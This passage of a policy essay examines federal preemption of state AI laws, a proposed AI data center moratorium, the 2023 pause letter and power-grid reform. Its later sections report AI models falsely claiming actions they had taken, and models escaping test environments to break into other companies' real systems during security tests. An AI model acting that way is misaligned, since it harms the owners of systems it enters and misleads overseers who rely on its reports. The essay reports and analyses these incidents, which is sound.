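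The limit on liability is the hardest of these to reconcile with permissionless innovation's reliance on the courts. Chilson and Smith argue that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and that the threat of lawsuits would make it restrict the model too much. They want injured people to sue whoever misused the model. That works when the misuser is a bank or a large employer, but the victim of a swindler with no money may have nobody to collect damages from, even if the developer could have prevented the harm cheaply.

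### From the moratorium to the 2026 elections

In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 29 votes to 24, the privacy association IAPP reported. Republicans had put it in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Because such bills must stick to budget matters, Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband funds. Chilson and Smith had proposed the same kind of leverage in March, though Cruz may not have got the idea from them. Republicans later exempted laws not specific to AI and cut the period to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored the five-year version and then turned against it, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Alvarez warns against reading too much into that vote, because many senators objected to the drafting and the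 procedure rather than to preemption itself.

The most common objection was that the moratorium would have overridden state laws without replacing them. Bullock argues that if Congress had done this with electricity in its early years, federal officials would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines. Alvarez points out that the Senate version had no exception for criminal law, so it might have blocked a Utah statute against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. CSMaP, a research center at New York University, grants that companies find uniform laws easier to follow, but objects to removing state laws without offering a federal one. The moratorium may also be unconstitutional. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors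 in it.

The signatories of the January 2026 letter reply that existing laws and federal agencies would still cover AI. Like permissionless innovation itself, this answer works better for hiring tools than for biological weapons. Airline deregulation gives the signatories some support. In 1978 Congress deregulated air fares and routes and barred the states from regulating them, and Bullock accepts that this kind of preemption can be wise. But Congress had decades of experience with airlines by then, and it left most state aviation law alone.

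Barkley's reply to the states is weaker. The National Conference of State Legislatures, or NCSL (2025), had strongly opposed the moratorium, and other state officials opposed preemption too. Barkley wrote that their unified opposition was "proof that we need it now more than ever." Their opposition is not evidence for preemption, though one might discount it somewhat because officials have an interest in keeping their own powers. If opposition from the states were evidence for preemption, nothing they could say would count against it.

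Fung (2025) proposed a compromise in *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank. Congress would pass a three-year moratorium, instead of a ten-year one, as an ordinary bill and use the time to write a national law.

Republican leaders instead tried in November 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. On December 11, with no statute in place, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Cooley's *AI Regulation*, he cited Colorado as a state that makes developers "embed ideological bias within models." The order relies on lawsuits against states and threats to their funding, much as Chilson and Smith had suggested. It also directs White House advisers to seek a preemption law from Congress. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the final version limits what that law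 should cover, after members of Congress from both parties objected to a leaked draft. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objected that the order creates a regulatory gap, as critics had said of the moratorium.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the White House can pressure legislators. In early 2026, it called an AI bill, HB 286, "unfixable" in a one-page memo to Utah lawmakers that gave no legal reasons. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Utah House set the bill aside without a final vote. So federal pressure helped stop an AI bill in the institute's home state without any preemption law.

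On March 20, 2026, the White House published the framework that Chilson welcomed. In it, the White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant ones," as quoted by an ArcaMax columnist. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, calls the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft avoids much of what Bullock and the Carnegie authors disliked about the moratorium, because it covers the area where they think federal rules make most sense and comes with a national framework. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports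 that a safety group still criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavy regulation and the president to veto it, and hopes they will compromise on a light federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The institute might still get its single national rule, but in return the Democrats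 will probably ask for more federal duties on AI companies than Chilson and Smith proposed. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws will stay.

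## AI risk, calls for a pause and the building of data centers

Some members of Congress want to go well beyond a federal standard for AI. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes certain AI laws. Koopman and Frazier replied in a syndicated article, which one site ran on April 7 under the headline *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* (2026). The article is probably Koopman's fullest statement on AI risk under his own name.

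The bill covers sites that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites of more than 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Existing data centers could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them, and builders would have to stop work on unfinished ones. The pause would last until Congress requires federal approval of AI products before their release and adopts policies to keep AI from displacing workers. Congress would also have to ensure that new data centers raise nobody's electricity bill, do not worsen climate change and have the consent of nearby communities.

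Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in June with nine cosponsors (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the bill as unlikely to pass in the current Congress, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a national data center pause.

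Sanders quotes at length from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on March 22, 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to step in if the labs would not agree quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures by the institute's count, but the labs did not pause.

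Koopman and Frazier argue that the bill repeats the letter's mistake, because AI runs on computing power and a halt to data centers would therefore halt AI. The letter's signers warned of catastrophe if development continued unchecked. Koopman and Frazier say it continued for three years, six times the length of the proposed pause, without a catastrophe, while companies made AI safer by releasing it and fixing what went wrong. They add that no one proposed a feasible system of governance that could have been set up during the pause. They conclude that pause advocates have "been wrong six times over" and deserve no more trust about data centers.

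### Whether a data center pause would stop AI

They are right that the bill aims to pause AI. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI."

The bill would probably slow AI rather than stop it, though. As a made-up example, suppose that every year AI companies triple their computing power and better methods triple what they get from each chip. Their effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. If a pause froze the number of chips, effective computing power would still triple each year, and companies would need two years to make the progress they now make in one. They could also move chips from serving customers to training new models.

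Companies might build abroad too. Sanders tries to prevent this by banning American exports of computing hardware to AI data centers in countries without comparable laws, but the ban would not stop China from using chips it makes itself. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, opposes a pause partly because he thinks it would let China write the rules. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), he still asks for policies on jobs lost to automation.

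Koopman and Frazier also warn that a pause would give whoever controls permitting the power to ration progress. This warning better fits the period after the pause, when communities could accept or reject each project, because nobody could issue permits during the pause itself. Koopman's work on taxis suggests a stronger objection. A freeze would make existing data centers scarce and valuable, much as New York's limit on taxi licenses protected existing license holders. A startup without its own data center would have to rent from its larger rivals.

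### What the signers predicted

Koopman and Frazier at first describe the 2023 letter fairly, writing that its signers thought further scaling without a halt "risked catastrophic outcomes." A few paragraphs later, they turn this into a claim that unrestricted development without governance "equals catastrophe." The signers did not claim that. They wrote that advanced AI "can pose profound risks" and put most of their fears as questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of civilization. They gave no date for a disaster or for their one flat prediction, that AI will cause dramatic economic and political disruption. By "That point is now," they meant it was time for independent review and limits on the growth of computing power.

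The signers are partly at fault, because a warning without a date or a probability is hard to refute. Koopman and Frazier can reasonably ask what evidence would count against it, though they name none that would count against their own view.

Their claim that nobody proposed a feasible governance regime, "including the signatories themselves," is much weaker. The letter lists new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Three weeks later the Future of Life Institute, whose president and executive director had signed the letter, published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), with seven recommendations. Outside auditors would certify powerful general-purpose models before release. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of specialized computing power. Developers would be strictly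 liable, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence.

In *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the Future of Life Institute later asked for licenses, audits before large training runs and an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. In 2024 it proposed a central federal authority for advanced AI. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil wanted a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. Miotti was affiliated with Conjecture, an AI company whose chief executive had signed the letter.

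Koopman and Frazier could argue that the proposals were not "feasible." A global cap would require rival governments to agree to it and let others check their compliance, which looks unlikely. Mandatory audits are more conventional, and the institute based its version on a draft law that the European Union has since enacted. Pause advocates had proposals, although they failed to persuade Congress. Sanders's bill contains another, which would require federal approval before release and is nearly the opposite of permissionless innovation.

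### Three years without a catastrophe

The quiet years since 2023 are evidence, but their strength depends on how large a danger someone expected. If the chance of a catastrophe in any half-year is *p*, the chance of six quiet half-years in a row is

(1 − *p*)⁶.

If *p* were 50 percent, the chance of six quiet half-years in a row would be about 1.6 percent, so the record nearly rules out that estimate. The chance rises to 94 percent if *p* is 1 percent. A reader who in 2023 thought a 1 percent danger and no danger at all were equally likely should therefore still give the 1 percent danger a probability of about 48.5 percent. A 1 percent chance every half-year adds up to about 18 percent over a decade.

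This calculation favors Koopman and Frazier because it holds the danger constant. The signers worried about systems that would keep getting stronger. Several years of safe use are good evidence that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is safe, but much weaker evidence that a model that can work alone for days is safe. The record does show that anyone who expected disaster from models slightly stronger than GPT-4 was wrong, which is a reason to trust their next forecast less.

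Koopman and Frazier add that people can't design institutions for a technology they have frozen, because they learn about it only by building and using it. The signers had asked for a narrower pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that it applied to training models larger than GPT-4, and not to other research or products already on the market. Companies and regulators could have kept learning from GPT-4, but they would have learned less about its successors, which is a real drawback of a pause.

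### Whether use made AI safer

The article's one piece of data is that GPT-5 "hallucinates," or states falsehoods as fact, 80 percent less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), where it has two conditions that Koopman and Frazier leave out. It applies to GPT-5 when the model reasons before answering, and with web search on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* give the underlying results:

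| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a major factual error, web search on | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| Individual claims with an error, web search on | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Hallucination rate on short factual questions, no web search | 46% | 40% | 13% |

The improvement is large in the model's most common uses and small when it has to answer short factual questions from memory. A model that makes fewer mistakes is not necessarily less dangerous, because it is also more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.

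OpenAI published better evidence for Koopman and Frazier's point. The company had found that o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, so it trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete a task. On a large set of conversations like those of real users, the share of deceptive responses fell from 4.8 percent with o3 to 2.1 percent with GPT-5. This looks a lot like the process of release, discovery and repair that Koopman and Frazier describe.

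OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on extra safeguards before release, calling this "a precautionary approach." Testers also spent 5,000 hours probing the model. So the safety of GPT-5, the article's own example, came partly from precaution against a harm that had not happened.

### Models that entered other companies' systems

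Koopman and Frazier wrote in the spring that bad outcomes so far reflected "familiar human failures, not systems escaping human control." By September that claim was much harder to maintain. Fortune (2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

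Human error was partly to blame. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company also faulted the models for discounting signs that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The incidents were far less serious than the catastrophes in the 2023 letter, so Koopman and Frazier can still say that nothing fundamentally broke. But they can no longer say that AI systems have always stayed under human control, because these models escaped it, at least briefly.

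One of the two OpenAI models was an unreleased research system. A rule that applies only after public release would not have covered it. Neither would the federal approval Sanders wants, since a company could train and test a model before applying. The company whose systems the models entered could still sue. The Future of Life Institute's proposed audits before training would come closer to addressing the problem, because auditors would check a lab's security in time to fix any flaws. Koopman told Congress in 2018 that he accepted narrow rules against clearly catastrophic harm. The 2026 article does not mention that exception, although he could support a narrow rule on the security of tests and still oppose Sanders's bill.

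A newer proposal avoids most of the article's criticism. On July 28, 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that AI researchers had published an open letter asking for tools that could slow automated AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that many of the signers "don't want a pause." They want the option of slowing down later, with third-party support. Labs would keep building and learning in the meantime, so the complaint about frozen technology doesn't apply. A critic would have to argue that governments or companies would use the tools too early or for the wrong reasons.

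### Building power faster

Instead of a pause, Koopman proposes removing the obstacles to building, especially for electricity. Chilson and Smith worked out the details in their March 2025 comment, using Texas as their model. From 2021 to 2023, the Texas grid operator added 25 gigawatts of generating capacity, while PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., added 15.

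They credit a Texas practice called "connect and manage." In PJM, a plant can earn extra payments for promising to be available when demand is highest. The operator therefore studies whether the network could deliver the plant's power at those times, and the owner may have to pay for expensive upgrades before connecting. Texas pays plants only for the electricity they produce. It connects them sooner, but the operator may order them to produce less when the grid is strained.

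Suppose a company builds a 100-megawatt solar farm on a line that has room for only 80 megawatts on the sunniest afternoons. In Texas the farm can open, sell all its power most of the time, and cut back to 80 megawatts on those afternoons. In PJM it might have to wait until someone strengthens the line. PJM does offer a connection without the extra payments, but Chilson and Smith say it takes just as long to get, so few owners want it. They ask federal regulators to aim for a one-year limit on connecting new plants and large users.

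This is the most convincing part of the institute's program, because the owner who gains from an early connection also bears the risk of losing sales. But Texas also has plenty of sun, wind and open land, so its rules may not explain the whole difference. Fast connection has not been enough, either. *The US needs a data center deal* (2026), an opinion article in The Hill, reports requests for more than 225 gigawatts of new demand in Texas, about three-quarters of it from data centers, on a grid where demand peaks at roughly 85 gigawatts. At the pace of 2021 to 2023, Texas would need 27 years to add that much capacity. Many of the requested projects will probably never be built, but adding capacity for even a quarter of the requested demand would take almost seven years. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* reports that Texas is now pausing data centers too.

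Chilson and Smith also want faster environmental reviews. Final environmental impact statements completed in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years and an average of 3.8, because a few very slow projects pulled up the average. Two in three reviews missed a two-year legal deadline. These delays account for only part of the five to 15 years that Koopman says a new energy plant spends on permitting, and many plants on private land never need a federal statement. Chilson and Smith would exempt more kinds of projects, put one agency in charge of each review and make agencies work at the same time instead of one after another.

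In January 2025 Koopman and Eli Dourado wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was unlawfully obstructing small reactors. Chilson and Smith cite the article when they urge the administration to settle a lawsuit by Texas, Utah and a reactor company. Under the settlement they want, states would license reactors small and safe enough to fall outside the commission's authority. The institute therefore wants to shift authority over small reactors from Washington to the states, and authority over AI from the states to Washington, in each case preferring the government it expects to allow more.

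### Bills, pollution and local consent

New power plants take years to build, so data centers can raise demand before new supply is ready. The University of Chicago reports that PJM expects its capacity surplus to turn into a shortfall of nearly 27 gigawatts by 2035, with data centers accounting for about 94 percent of the growth in demand. Even analysts who oppose a pause accept that this can raise electricity bills. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) attributes much of the scarcity to earlier government interventions, but gives an estimate that growth in peak demand, mainly from data centers, caused about half of a recent rise in PJM's capacity costs. The free-market Cato Institute concedes modest bill increases in some communities and calls them a fixable policy problem.

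One fix is to charge data centers the full cost of serving them. If a utility spends $100 million on equipment for a data center and spreads the cost over 400,000 households, each pays $250. If the data center pays instead, the households owe nothing, as long as its contract requires it to keep paying even if it closes early. The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion article against that city's pause, recommends such rates, along with standards for water use and local rules on siting and noise. Full-cost rates would meet the objection about bills without stopping construction, and they fit Koopman's principles fairly well because companies would pay for what they use.

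Pollution is harder to deal with through prices alone. Chilson and Smith want grid rules that account for data centers' ability to shift their demand. MIT CPC's *Data Centers and the Grid* (2025) finds that shifting data centers' power use to cheaper hours could cut emissions by up to 40 percent in Texas, where wind and solar are plentiful. In the Mid-Atlantic, the same flexibility would lower costs by 4 percent but raise emissions by up to 3 percent, because coal plants would run more. Chilson and Smith would also bar agencies from considering cumulative effects in environmental reviews. If five gas plants opened near one town, each might then pass its own review without any agency considering the combined exhaust that residents would breathe.

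Sanders and Frazier also disagree about who should decide where data centers are built. In May 2026, according to Platformer, Gallup found that 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear plant. Sanders would give affected communities the right to refuse, but Frazier would not. In *America's AI future needs a national strategy* (2026), he argues that the federal government must keep short-term local politics from undermining national interests. He has written elsewhere that Congress should compensate the places that bear the burdens, while courts stop states from opting out. Compensation might satisfy people who worry about noise or property values, but it would do little for those who object to AI itself, and Frazier's plan would leave them no way to refuse.

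People can oppose a data center pause without sharing Koopman's view of AI regulation. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* discusses New York's order, which stops state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The paper argues that a pause achieves little unless officials use the time to collect data, require more transparency and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Koopman and Frazier object to the pause because it would hold AI back, while Brookings worries that officials will stop construction for a year and still not know how much power and water the data centers use.
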